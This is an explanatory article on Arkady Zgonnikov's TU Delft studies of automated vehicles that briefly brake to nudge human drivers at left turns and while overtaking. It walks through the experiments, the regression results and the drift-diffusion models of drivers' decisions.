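# Arkady Zgonnikov's research on automated vehicles that nudge human drivers through their movement

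## The problem: an automated vehicle meets a driver who may cross its path

On ordinary roads, the software that drives an automated vehicle (AV) has to predict what human drivers are about to do. The unprotected left turn is a standard case. In a country that drives on the right, a driver turning left at a junction without a green arrow has to cross the oncoming lane. Suppose an AV is approaching in that lane and has the right of way. The driver should let it pass but may judge that there is room to turn first. Until the driver's car moves, the software can only estimate whether the driver will turn or wait, and the driver may not have decided yet.

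Arkady Zgonnikov and four colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands asked whether the AV could influence that decision through its own movement. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024), 19 people drove in a simulator and met an AV that changed its speed as it approached. They were more likely to turn first when the AV braked briefly, but brief acceleration had no clear effect.

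Zgonnikov is an assistant professor in Delft's Department of Cognitive Robotics, where he models how people decide and act in traffic. One recent model, developed jointly with the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how a careful driver avoids a collision, and Waymo (2026) uses it as a benchmark for its own cars. He also works on meaningful human control, the requirement that an automated system responds to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour traces back to people able to take responsibility for it. On his TU Delft staff page, *Dr. A. (Arkady) Zgonnikov*, he calls this the overarching goal of his research. It is also the subject of *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025). His co-authors on the nudging paper are Niek Beckers, Ashwin George and David Abbink, from his own department, and Catholijn Jonker, from Delft's Department of Intelligent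 Systems.

### How drivers judge a gap

When the paths of two road users intersect, one of them must decide whether to cross in front of the other or wait until it has passed. Traffic researchers call this decision "gap acceptance". It arises at junctions, at pedestrian crossings and in lane changes on motorways. The Delft group calls crossing first "Go" and waiting "Stay".

The driver's decision depends heavily on time-to-arrival (TTA), the time the approaching vehicle would need to reach the driver at its current speed, which is its distance divided by that speed. In the nudging experiment, the AV came into view 80 metres away. At 17.8 metres per second (about 64 km/h), its TTA was 80 / 17.8, or 4.5 seconds. At 14.5 metres per second (about 52 km/h), it was 5.5 seconds. An AV that brakes therefore lengthens its TTA almost at once, well before its position differs much from that of a car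 that held its speed.

Traffic engineers have long treated the decision as depending on whether the gap in traffic exceeds a threshold. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives the usual figures for junctions with stop signs. Drivers on the side road are likely to cross if the gap exceeds about 6 seconds, and to merge if it exceeds about 4 seconds.

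In a 2022 experiment reported in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula asked 16 people to make left turns in a simulator and varied the oncoming car's time to arrival (TTA) and distance separately. The drivers turned before the car in 47% of cases. They did so more often when the TTA was longer, and also when the car was farther away at the same TTA. For example, a car 90 metres away at 18 metres per second and one 150 metres away at 30 metres per second both arrive in five seconds, but drivers were more willing to turn in front of the more distant one. They seem to combine time and distance in their judgement, and individuals differed a good deal in how much weight they gave to each. A single cut-off in seconds is therefore a poor way for an AV's software to predict what a particular driver will do.

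### Signalling by movement

Human drivers often settle such encounters by communicating explicitly, for example by flashing their headlights or waving each other through. An AV may have nobody at the wheel to wave, so engineers have proposed fitting it with external displays. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, cite experiments in which such displays helped pedestrians understand what an AV would do, with written text among the most effective designs.

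Implicit communication relies on the vehicle's own movement rather than on lights, displays or text. Scarì and colleagues cite Risto and colleagues, who found in 2017 that road users read early slowing, creeping forward and stopping short as purposeful signals. The nudging paper concerns only this kind of communication. Its AV had no external display, and both front seats were empty.

Most earlier studies of implicit communication looked at a car that clearly gives way, either by braking to a standstill or by slowing for a long time. A few tested movements that researchers had designed to be confusing. Zgonnikov and colleagues tested a much subtler movement, a dip in speed from which the AV recovers within about two seconds. They acknowledge that this subtlety makes the movement ambiguous, because a car that brakes and then speeds up again appears first to yield and then to take priority.

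### Controllers that plan around people's reactions

The idea that an AV might deliberately influence other drivers came from robotics. Older planning software treats a human-driven car as a moving obstacle, predicting its path and staying out of the way. This is safe but overly cautious, and it ignores how people respond to what the AV does. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) built that response into the planning. Researchers now call this type of software an interaction-aware controller.

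In the learning stage, engineers record people driving in a simulator and infer a reward function, a weighted sum of things the drivers appear to care about, such as keeping clear of other cars and the road's edge. In the planning stage, the controller uses this function to predict how the person would respond to each manoeuvre open to the AV, then picks the one that works out best for the AV given that response. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the AV moves and the human reacts.

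Some of the simulated car's behaviour looked like communication, although nobody had programmed any signals. At an intersection, it inched forward to see whether it could go, or reversed a little so that the other driver would go first. The same approach can produce pushier driving. In the first version of the work, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) reported a car that merged in front of people to make them slow down and blocked two lanes to move them into a third.

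Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, took this as a sign that engineers were optimising the wrong thing. A car that counts only its own safety and progress becomes more aggressive as its planning improves. They added a term for the inconvenience that the AV causes:

$$C_{\text{AV}} = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{alt}})$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the AV's ordinary cost, $C_{\text{human}}$ is the other driver's cost under the AV's plan, and $C_{\text{alt}}$ is the driver's cost in some better alternative. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much courtesy counts. The AV incurs a penalty for making the driver worse off than in the alternative but earns no bonus for making the driver better off.

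The AV's behavior then depends on the choice of alternative. Sun and colleagues simulated a human driver turning right into the path of an AV that was driving straight on, which is close to the Delft problem. If the alternative is that the AV holds its speed, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the courteous AV goes first. If the alternative is a world without the AV, or one where the AV does all it can to help, the courteous AV brakes and lets the driver in. So a rule of courtesy doesn't tell an AV with priority whether to help a waiting driver until someone decides what the driver could fairly have expected.

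This research was weaker on how real people respond to such controllers. Sun and colleagues relied on simulated drivers and recordings of human traffic. Sadigh's controller was tested on real people, but only eight of them, in a simulator that showed the road from above. According to Scarì and colleagues, that evaluation relied mainly on inspecting averaged trajectories by eye, and only coarse outcomes, such as who yielded, were analysed systematically. Zgonnikov and colleagues complain more generally that engineers in the field almost never compare their models of human behaviour with the behaviour itself, and that they tend to show their controllers in a few hand-picked scenes.

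### Experiments with scripted cars

Researchers in human factors and traffic psychology, by contrast, usually script the AV so that every participant encounters the same movement and any difference in response has a clear cause. They have used this method to study how drivers, pedestrians and cyclists react to AVs that brake, shift sideways or pitch forward, mostly in situations where the human has the right of way. The AV must then yield, and the open question is how. When the AV has priority, it doesn't have to act, and there was little evidence on how people would respond if it did. The nudging study used the scripted method to test this.

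The engineers' side has since caught up somewhat. Scarì and colleagues found that more groups now test their controllers with human drivers, though usually to show that the software can run in real time. One of the most thorough studies in their review recorded 24 participants' brain activity and their ratings of safety and comfort, but each participant encountered the controller in only three trials.

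Scarì and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Sadigh's controller. Twenty people drove in pairs through a motorway merge in virtual reality. They believed that they would meet only each other, but in half of the trials the other car was the AV. The AV performed fairly well by the usual measures. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the AV and 1% with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. The order in which the cars merged differed significantly only when the participant was joining the motorway. Yet participants spent more time looking at the AV than at a human-driven car, and they felt safe less often at the end of the merge with the AV. Several called its driving unpredictable or aggressive.

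The study was small, and most participants were Delft students and researchers. The simulator had no mirrors, so people had to turn their heads to see the other car. The team also had to retune the controller for the new setting, so it is hard to say how much of the awkwardness comes from the original design. Still, the study suggests that measuring only success rates, as most engineers do, can miss a burden on the other driver.

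Scarì and colleagues also criticize human-factors experiments for still mostly using "dummy" AVs that never react to the participant. This applies to the nudging experiment, whose AV followed a fixed speed profile whatever the driver did. A mathematical model of the driver links the experiment to the engineers' work. In this model, evidence for going or staying builds up over time. A controller could in principle use the model to predict how the driver would respond to the AV's movements.

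### Why nudge a driver who ought to wait

The word "nudge" comes from behavioural economics. Zgonnikov and colleagues quote the 2008 definition by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in which a nudge is a feature of the way a choice is set up that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing any option or changing the economic incentives much. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". In the Delft studies, the term means only a short change of speed followed by an opposite change that restores the original speed.

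The authors call their work "loosely inspired" by the economic idea of a nudge. They note that a small sideways movement or a blink of the headlights could equally count as one, and they want the concept translated more rigorously before anyone generalises from their results. Braking also fits the economic idea only loosely, because it makes the gap slightly longer as well as changing how the choice appears to the driver.

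*Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) explains that a car with the right of way may still have to slow down to prevent a collision if another driver accepts the gap and turns across its path. This can become an emergency in a fraction of a second. An AV could reduce the danger by slowing early for every waiting car, but it would then give up its priority to many drivers who were going to wait anyway. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest the nudge as a middle course, which might help a hesitating driver decide while leaving the AV's own plan nearly unchanged.

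The manoeuvre delays the AV's arrival at the junction by only about a quarter of a second. In the experiment, the AV slowed by 4 metres per second over one second and regained that speed over the next, which left it 4 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The experiment did not include passengers, so it did not test what they would think of the manoeuvre.

The gain in certainty is harder to establish, because a driver who is more likely to go is not always easier to predict. A nudge that raises the chance of the driver turning first from 50% to 90% helps the AV plan, but one that raises it from 10% to 50% leaves the AV less certain of what the driver will do. Software that used brief braking to reduce uncertainty would therefore need to predict accurately, before braking, what the driver would otherwise do and how much the braking would change that.

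## What brief braking did to drivers' decisions

### The left-turn experiment

The left-turn experiment had 19 participants, 16 men and three women aged 22 to 28, all with a driving licence. Zgonnikov and colleagues recruited them on a university campus and had them drive with a gaming steering wheel and pedals in front of a 55-inch screen. A navigation voice guided them through a grid of city streets. At each left turn, a parked truck blocked their lane. Once they stopped behind it, the truck drove off and revealed the AV, 80 metres away in the oncoming lane. The participants knew that the oncoming cars drove themselves, and there was no other traffic.

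The AV's TTA at that moment was either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. It held its speed for a quarter of a second and then followed one of five speed profiles for two seconds. In the baseline condition, its speed stayed constant. In the acceleration nudge, the reverse of the braking nudge, it sped up for one second and then slowed down for one second. In the two longer manoeuvres, it braked or accelerated at the nudges' rate of 4 m/s² for the full two seconds and ended up 8 metres per second slower or faster.

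Each participant faced every combination of profile and initial TTA 20 times, which gave 3,800 decisions. The team also included AVs that were very close and fast, or far away and slow, so that always going or always waiting would not work. They left those trials out of the analysis.

The team could tell Go from Stay by which car passed through the junction first, but response times were harder to measure. For Go decisions the team used the first press of the accelerator after the AV appeared, but in 30% of Go trials the participant was already pressing the pedal while the truck pulled away. Waiting involves no pedal press, so the team asked participants to press a button on the steering wheel as soon as they had decided to stay. They didn't press it in 11% of Stay trials. These gaps don't affect the counts of Go and Stay, but the Go response times probably underrepresent the most eager drivers.

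### What one second of braking changes

The nudge changes the AV's TTA a great deal for a moment and very little in the end. Take the AV that starts with a TTA of 5.5 seconds, which means a speed of 14.55 metres per second. It covers 3.64 metres before it starts to brake. During the second of braking it covers another 12.55 metres, and its speed falls to 10.55 metres per second. At 1.25 seconds its TTA is therefore

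$$\frac{80 - 3.64 - 12.55}{10.55} \approx 6.05 \text{ seconds}$$

At constant speed, the TTA would have been 4.25 seconds by then. One second later, the AV is back at its original speed, and the driver has a lasting gain of only about 0.28 seconds.

A driver who decides while the AV is braking therefore sees a larger gap than the one they will get. The Go responses that the team could measure took about 0.6 seconds on average. At that point the AV had been braking for about a third of a second, and its TTA was about 5.4 seconds instead of 4.9. Most of these drivers had probably committed to going before the AV began to speed up again.

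### How often drivers went first

To separate the effect of each profile from the participants' differing boldness, Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression in which every participant had their own baseline. For a typical participant, it gives the probability $p$ of going first as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -9.30 + 1.82 \cdot \text{TTA}_0 + b$$

where $\text{TTA}_0$ is the initial TTA in seconds and $b$ is the coefficient for the AV's speed profile. The left-hand side is known as the log-odds. At constant speed and an initial TTA of 4.5 seconds it comes to −1.11, a probability of 25%. The braking nudge adds 0.50, which raises the probability to 35%. The same conversion for the other conditions gives:

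| Speed profile | Coefficient $b$ | Go at 4.5 s | Go at 5.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | −0.78 | 13% | 48% |
| Acceleration nudge | −0.13 (not significant) | 22% | 64% |
| Constant speed | 0 | 25% | 67% |
| Braking nudge | 0.50 | 35% | 77% |
| Long braking | 1.50 | 60% | 90% |

The braking nudge changed about one decision in ten. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.14, which gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.8, so at 4.5 seconds the true increase could be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 17. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the regression assumes that the nudge shifted everyone's log-odds by the same amount. It uses this assumption because versions that let the effect vary between people failed to converge. With 19 participants, a few unusually responsive ones could account for much of the average.

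Drivers could have responded to the braking without thinking of it as a message. They may simply have used the extra room it gave them. An additional second of initial TTA raises the log-odds by 1.82, so the nudge had about the same effect as 0.27 seconds of extra time, which is almost exactly what the AV lost by braking. But a driver who decides after 0.6 seconds can't know how much time the AV will eventually lose, and the acceleration nudge had no clear effect even though it took 4 metres away from the driver. It seems more likely that drivers responded to the gap as it looked when they decided.

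The result for acceleration may be weak partly because accelerating changed TTA less than braking did. TTA is distance divided by speed, so losing 4 metres per second changes it more than gaining 4. In the 5.5-second condition, the braking nudge lengthened TTA by 1.8 seconds at its peak, while the acceleration nudge shortened it by only 1.0. The data are also compatible with acceleration having a modest deterrent effect, because the coefficient could be as low as −0.4.

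The coefficient for long braking was three times that for the nudge. The two manoeuvres are identical for the first 1.25 seconds, so drivers who went before then could not have told them apart. The additional effect of long braking must have come from drivers who were still undecided at that point, or who changed their minds when the AV kept slowing.

This overlap also makes the nudge result harder to interpret. Over 200 analysed turns, a participant would have seen that half the AVs that started to brake kept braking. Anyone who noticed this had some reason to expect more room than the nudge gave. People who only ever met AVs that braked and then sped up again might learn to ignore the braking, and the experiment doesn't show whether the nudge would still affect their decisions.

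### Response times and complaints

The braking nudge had no significant effect on how quickly drivers decided, although one might expect faster decisions if it helped hesitant drivers make up their minds. Compared with constant speed, it changed Go response times by about 0.001 seconds and Stay times by 0.05 seconds. The acceleration nudge made Stay decisions about 0.1 seconds faster, which just missed significance. Long braking delayed Go decisions by 0.26 seconds on average, mostly when the initial TTA was 5.5 seconds.

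Across all conditions, Go responses came about a second earlier than Stay responses. Some of that difference may be due to how responses were measured, because going required a foot movement that was already part of the task, while staying required people to remember an extra button press.

Participants could press another button whenever they found the AV's behaviour "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". The team did not collect positive ratings because they expected few and didn't want to add another button. Their regression, converted as before, implies that a typical participant who waited for an AV with an initial TTA of 5.5 seconds complained in about 3% of trials at constant speed, 6% with the braking nudge and 47% with long braking. Participants rarely complained when they went first, whatever the AV did.

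The increase for the nudge is statistically weak (p = 0.03, one of four comparisons with constant speed). The reaction to long braking is clear, and the AV's distance and speed suggest a reason for it. After two seconds of braking, the AV was still 55 metres away and moving at only 6.5 metres per second. A driver who had chosen to wait then had to wait another eight seconds for it to pass, instead of about three. The nudge changed behaviour less but spared waiting drivers most of this annoyance.

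### No effect in overtaking

A second experiment, reported in *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024), tested the idea on a rural road, where a driver who wants to overtake has to judge the gap to an oncoming car. The researchers expected brief braking by the oncoming car to make people more willing to overtake, as it had made them more willing to turn, but they found no evidence that it did.

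The 30 participants, half of them women, were between 18 and 35 years old, with an average age of 24. In each trial they followed a car that hid the road ahead and slowed from 60 to 45 km/h, which gave them a reason to overtake. When they began to pull out, an oncoming car appeared 240 or 280 metres away with a TTA of 6 or 10 seconds. TTA here means the distance between the participant's car and the oncoming car divided by their combined speed. The oncoming car either held its speed or braked for two seconds and then took two seconds to recover. It braked at 2.5 m/s² in the weak nudge and at 5 m/s² in the strong one.

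Across the 3,438 decisions analysed, neither the weak nudge (coefficient 0.06, p = 0.56) nor the strong one (0.07, p = 0.51) measurably changed drivers' choices. Response times did not measurably change either. Given its standard error of 0.10, the strong nudge's coefficient could be as high as about 0.27, which would raise a probability near 50% by no more than 7 percentage points. The effect in the left-turn experiment was 0.50, well outside that range.

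This is surprising because these nudges were larger than the one at the junction. The slowest oncoming car appeared 240 metres away with a TTA of 10 seconds. If the participant was driving at 45 km/h, that car was doing about 41 km/h, and the strong nudge brought it almost to a standstill. After two seconds of braking, its TTA would have been about 14 seconds, compared with 8 at constant speed, yet participants were no more likely to overtake.

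Mohammad and colleagues think people may not have noticed the braking at such distances. Drivers judge an oncoming car's approach partly from how fast its image grows. For a given change in speed, the change in that growth rate falls with the square of the distance, so at 240 metres it is a ninth of what it is at 80. Even the strong nudge changed the car's speed only two and a half times as much as the left-turn nudge, so it would have changed the growth rate less than a third as much. Mohammad and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rettenmaier and Bengler in which drivers at a narrow passage did adapt to an oncoming car's speed changes, from about 50 metres away.

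The participants' use of distance fits this explanation. They were more willing to overtake when the TTA was longer, so they took some account of speed, but an extra 40 metres of distance affected their decisions more than an extra four seconds of TTA. After two seconds, the strong nudge left the oncoming car only about 10 metres farther away than it would otherwise have been, so someone judging mainly by distance would have had little to react to.

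The authors also suggest that the screen's resolution may have been too coarse to show small changes in a distant car. If so, drivers on a real road might respond where these participants did not. The experiment can't separate the limits of the screen from those of human eyesight, since both make small changes harder to see at a distance. A test on a sharper display, or with a real car on a closed road, could separate them.

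They also mention that people as young as their participants take more risks in simulators, perhaps because of experience with video games, so the participants may have paid less attention to what the oncoming car did. This seems the weakest of their explanations, because the left-turn participants were just as young and responded to a smaller nudge.

### Whether drivers treat AVs differently

In the left-turn experiment every oncoming car was an AV, so the results don't show whether a human-driven car would have had the same effect. Mohammad and colleagues made that comparison for overtaking. The same program drove the oncoming car in both of their sessions, but in one they told participants that the experimenter was driving it. The experimenter pretended to steer at a second simulator, out of the participant's sight, and the participant wore noise-cancelling headphones so as not to hear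 that the controls did nothing. The car had an animated driver in this session, while in the other it was presented as an AV, with an empty seat and a laser scanner on its roof.

Participants made very similar decisions in the two sessions. For those who met the AV first, the difference in willingness to overtake was practically zero (p = 0.96). In the preprint's analysis, which did not separate participants by session order, the difference was 0.12 in log-odds (about three percentage points near an even chance), also not significant. If anything, people were slightly more willing to overtake in front of the supposed human. A few individuals differed noticeably between sessions, though not all in the same direction. These comparisons depend on participants having believed the story.

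Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether drivers and pedestrians accept smaller gaps in front of AVs. Mohammad and colleagues noticed that researchers had told participants beforehand how the AV would behave in the two studies that found an effect in drivers, but not in three studies that found no difference. They suggest that the effect depends on people's prior expectations. They did not tell their own participants how the AV would behave.

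People who share the road with robotaxis every day have had a chance to form expectations of them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used public recordings from Waymo's cars to examine how closely human drivers cut in ahead of other vehicles. They compared 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car. The difference was almost unchanged when they included only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

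The authors suggest that drivers may be taking advantage of a cautious machine, or may simply have learned, correctly, that the AV brakes reliably. But the closest cut-ins, at under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). The cars that cut in were also typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 4 km/h for human-driven targets. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, and the authors matched the speed of the car behind but not this difference in speed. They also acknowledge that a Waymo leaves more space in front of itself, which changes what other drivers can do, and that traffic may have been denser around some of the human-driven cars. The recordings also don't show what any driver intended.

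In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) raised a similar objection to studies in which people follow AVs more closely than human-driven cars. Most of these studies conclude that drivers behave differently because the car ahead is automated, but other factors may produce the same pattern.

The recordings therefore don't refute the simulator result, and the two situations are hardly comparable. A driver who cuts in too close to a Waymo can usually count on it to brake. But misjudging an overtaking manoeuvre risks a head-on collision, so drivers have little reason to overtake more boldly just because the oncoming car is driverless.

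How an AV drives may matter more to human drivers than the fact that it is automated. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings from Waymo's cars with those from the ride-hailing company Lyft's, at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Lyft's cars drove more cautiously, and human drivers seemed more inclined to push ahead of them. When a human crossed first, the peak braking the AV needed to avoid a conflict averaged 0.65 m/s² for Lyft's cars and 0.39 for Waymo's. Between human drivers, the averages were 0.61 in the Lyft recordings and 0.53 in Waymo's. Human drivers therefore demanded about as much braking of Lyft's cars as of one another, and less of Waymo's. The two fleets drove in different cities, so local habits may account for some of the contrast.

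## How the model explains and predicts a driver's choice

The regression for the left-turn experiment covers only the five speed profiles that participants encountered. To choose when and how hard to brake, an AV's software has to predict how drivers would respond to untested speed changes. Zgonnikov and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to make these predictions. Psychologists have used such models since the 1970s to explain simple choices in the laboratory. In these models, noisy evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, each representing a choice.

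### From evidence to decision

Let $x$ be the evidence at a given moment, with positive values favouring Go and negative values favouring Stay. It changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The drift $s(t)$ is the average rate at which the evidence moves towards one choice. The noise $\varepsilon(t)$ represents imperfect perception and explains why the same person can choose differently in identical situations. The driver decides to go when $x$ reaches the upper boundary, $+b$, and to stay when it reaches the lower one, $-b$. Boundaries that are farther apart make decisions slower but less dependent on noise. The evidence may start at zero or, if there is an initial bias, closer to one boundary. The model also adds a non-decision time for seeing the car and moving a foot or hand.

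In most laboratory tasks the evidence stays the same while the person decides, but an approaching car gets closer all the time. In their 2022 left-turn study, Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore let the drift follow the gap:

$$s(t) = \alpha\,(\text{TTA}(t) + \beta\, d(t) - \theta)$$

Here $d$ is the car's distance in metres, and $\beta$ is the weight of a metre of distance relative to a second of TTA. The drift changes sign when the combined gap equals the critical value $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gap affects the evidence compared with the noise.

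The 2022 study covered 1,878 turns, always in front of cars at constant speed. When drivers went first, they took longer to start if the TTA was longer. A model with fixed boundaries implies the opposite, because a longer TTA is stronger evidence for Go and should bring the decision sooner. The team's explanation was urgency. When the car is close, there is little time left to turn, so drivers settle for less evidence. In the model, the boundaries shrink as TTA falls:

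$$b(t) = \pm\frac{b_0}{1 + e^{-k(\text{TTA}(t) - \tau)}}$$

The parameter $k$ sets how sharply the boundaries shrink, and $\tau$ is the TTA at which they are at half their full height, $b_0$. Two simpler models with fixed boundaries matched the drivers' choices equally well but predicted the wrong pattern of response times.

The team also fitted the model to eight of the nine combinations of TTA and distance and used it to predict the ninth, repeating this for each combination. The predictions were fairly accurate. The largest error was in the response times for a car 150 metres away with a TTA of 4 seconds, which means a speed of 135 km/h.

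### Eight versions for the nudging data

The nudging experiment included cars that changed speed, and it measured response times for Stay as well as Go. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore reopened three yes-or-no questions about the model:

- Does braking or accelerating affect the drift directly, beyond its effect on TTA?
- Do drivers start with a bias?
- Do the boundaries shrink?

The second question arose because the navigation voice had told participants to turn left, so they may already have been inclined to go when they saw the car.

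The possible combinations of answers give eight models. The team fitted each one to 1,782 decisions from the constant-speed, long-braking and long-acceleration trials, and kept the nudge trials for a later test. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rises with poor fit and with each adjustable parameter, so a lower score is better.

| Model | No initial bias | Initial bias |
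|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary, no acceleration term | 5050 | 4610 |
| Shrinking boundary, no acceleration term | 5072 | 4622 |
| Fixed boundary, acceleration term | 5063 | 4620 |
| Shrinking boundary, acceleration term | 5090 | 4638 |

Adding a bias lowers the score by at least 440 points, while adding a shrinking boundary or an acceleration term raises it slightly. With this many decisions, each extra parameter adds a penalty of about 7.5 points, and neither of those two additions improved the fit enough to offset it. The team chose the model with a bias, a fixed boundary and no acceleration term, which they call Model 2.

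Model 2 matched the timing of Go responses but underestimated how much long acceleration deterred drivers from going at the shorter TTA and how much long braking encouraged them to go at the longer one. Models without a bias matched the proportions of Go and Stay more closely, but their Go responses came about 0.3 seconds too late, when drivers' actual responses took only about 0.6 seconds. These models also implied that seeing the car and pressing the pedal took almost no time.

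The acceleration term bears on whether drivers read braking as a signal to go. If they do, braking might be expected to influence them beyond the larger gap it creates. The data showed no sign of this, although studies of pedestrians had found such an effect. Zgonnikov and colleagues point out that acceleration may have been hard to see at 80 metres on a simulator screen. They also suggest that longer, stronger braking might work as a conscious signal where a subtle nudge does not.

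### One decision in numbers

The arithmetic that follows uses the paper's fitted values to work through a single decision, which the paper itself doesn't do. The values are $\alpha$ = 0.55, $\beta$ = 0.005 and $\theta$ = 6.8, with boundaries at ±1.3. The evidence starts at about 0.87, which is 0.67 of the way from zero to the Go boundary.

When the AV appears 80 metres away with a TTA of 5.5 seconds, the drift is

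$$0.55 \times (5.5 + 0.005 \times 80 - 6.8) \approx -0.5$$

So the evidence favours Stay from the beginning, yet a typical participant went first in about two thirds of such trials at constant speed. In the model, this is mainly due to the head start. The evidence begins only 0.43 from the Go boundary and 2.17 from the Stay boundary, so a little noise is often enough to produce a Go decision. If the drift stayed at −0.5 and the noise had the same scale as in the 2022 model, drivers would go 63% of the time, compared with 22% from a neutral starting point. Both figures are somewhat too high because the drift becomes more negative as the car approaches.

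After 1.25 seconds, the drift is about −1.2 if the AV has held its speed, but only about −0.2 if it has been braking for the past second. A second later, once the AV has returned to its original speed, the drift is about −1.7. The nudge therefore never makes the evidence favour Go, but it briefly almost stops the drift towards Stay, which leaves more time for noise to push an undecided driver across the nearby Go boundary.

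This also limits which drivers the nudge can affect. The average Go response took 0.6 seconds, of which 0.19 seconds is non-decision time in the model. The average Go decision was therefore complete after about 0.4 seconds, when the AV had been braking for only 0.15 seconds. In the model, most of the extra Go decisions produced by the nudge have to come from slower drivers.

The size of the head start is less certain than the BIC scores suggest. The model gives both responses the same non-decision time, although Stay required an extra button press. If that press takes longer than pressing the accelerator, the delay can show up in the fit as a bias towards Go.

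In *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) had 17 drivers in a left-turn task press a button for either choice, turning (Go) or waiting (Stay). Their fitted non-decision time was 1.51 seconds, eight times as long as in the nudging study. They report no significant difference between Go and Stay times, but they tested the difference for a car at zero distance. At the 70 and 90 metres they used, their coefficients imply that Stay responses came 0.6 to 0.8 seconds later. So drivers probably do take longer to decide to wait, but a head start of two thirds of the way may be too large.

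### Predicting the nudges

Model 2 predicted the withheld nudge trials well overall, reproducing how often drivers went first and how quickly they did so. Its main error was in the braking nudge, where it predicted Stay responses 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later than the actual average of about 1.6 seconds.

The team also compared the model's full spread of response times with the drivers' in 20 combinations of speed profile, TTA and choice, and the model matched 19. In one of those 19, the response times had two peaks. When the AV braked for the full two seconds from a TTA of 5.5 seconds, most drivers who went did so within a second, but a few went much later. In the model, the late responses occur when noise first pushes the evidence towards Stay and the growing gap then brings it back.

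The exception was the Stay decision in the braking nudge at the same initial TTA. The model predicted a second peak around two seconds, when the AV speeds up again and the evidence for Stay becomes strong, but real drivers showed only one. Many had evidently decided early on to wait, when the AV was still braking and that evidence was weak.

This was a fairly easy test. The model had not been fitted to responses to the nudges, but it had been fitted to other decisions by the same drivers, and the braking nudge is identical to long braking for the first 1.25 seconds. The team also had to leave out trials without a response time. Most of these were Go decisions, so the fitted model makes drivers look more cautious than they were.

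Zgonnikov and colleagues then simulated braking nudges that nobody has tested on people. The AV appeared 90 metres away with a TTA of 6 seconds, and they varied how hard it braked and for how long. Harder and longer braking made the simulated drivers more likely to go but also slower to decide, except in the most extreme cases. If this prediction is right, an AV that brakes harder or longer to get a quick decision from a hesitant driver would usually delay that decision.

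Even when the AV slowed from 15 to 2.5 metres per second, the model predicted a 98% probability of Go, although one would expect every driver to turn. The prediction falls short of 100% because in a few simulated trials noise pushes the evidence to the Stay boundary early, which ends the decision. A real driver who had decided to wait could still change their mind on seeing that the car had almost stopped.

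### Confidence and changes of mind

Bontje and Zgonnikov found evidence that drivers keep weighing the situation after deciding. After each turn, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they had been when they decided. Drivers who went first were more confident when the gap was large, while drivers who waited were less confident when it was large.

A standard drift-diffusion model has difficulty explaining why a driver's confidence depends on the size of the gap. Every Go decision ends at the same boundary, so unless the boundary moves, the driver has the same amount of evidence whether the gap was large or small. Confidence can differ if evidence keeps accumulating after the decision. For example, after a driver decides to wait in front of a large gap, the evidence tends to move back towards Go, and confidence in the decision falls.

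Letting evidence accumulate for one more second after the decision reduced the model's typical error in predicting confidence ratings from 0.403 to 0.107 points. Another model, in which separate tallies for Go and Stay race each other, explained choices and response times about as well, but the extra second did not improve its predictions of confidence (the error was 0.258 without it and 0.274 with it). The support for accumulation after the decision therefore depends on assuming a single tally. Participants gave their ratings only after turning, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings.

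None of these models allows later evidence to reverse a choice. Bontje and Zgonnikov excluded such reversals, which made up 3.4% of decisions. In most of them, the driver announced Go and then waited. The oncoming cars never slowed down, so we can't tell from this study how often a nudge would cause the opposite change, from Wait to Go.

### From left turns to other encounters

The fitted values depend on the experiment they came from. In the nudging study, every AV in the analysis appeared at 80 metres, so the data give little information about the effect of distance on its own. With $\beta$ at 0.005, moving a car from 90 to 150 metres at the same TTA would matter no more than adding 0.3 seconds. But the 2022 drivers were clearly more willing to go in front of a more distant car, and Bontje and Zgonnikov, who did vary distance, estimated $\beta$ at 0.109.

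For overtaking, Mohammad and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The best had fixed boundaries and a starting point that moved towards overtaking when the participant was driving faster. It reproduced all ten patterns the team had identified in the data, while their earlier model, with shrinking boundaries, reproduced seven.

In this version, the drift depends mainly on distance, as the participants' choices did. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\beta$ = 0.52, an extra 40 metres raises the drift by about 1.0, but an extra four seconds of TTA raises it by only 0.2. A second of strong braking by the slowest oncoming car therefore raises the drift by only about 0.2 compared with constant speed, while a second of slightly gentler braking raises it by about 1.0 in the left-turn model.

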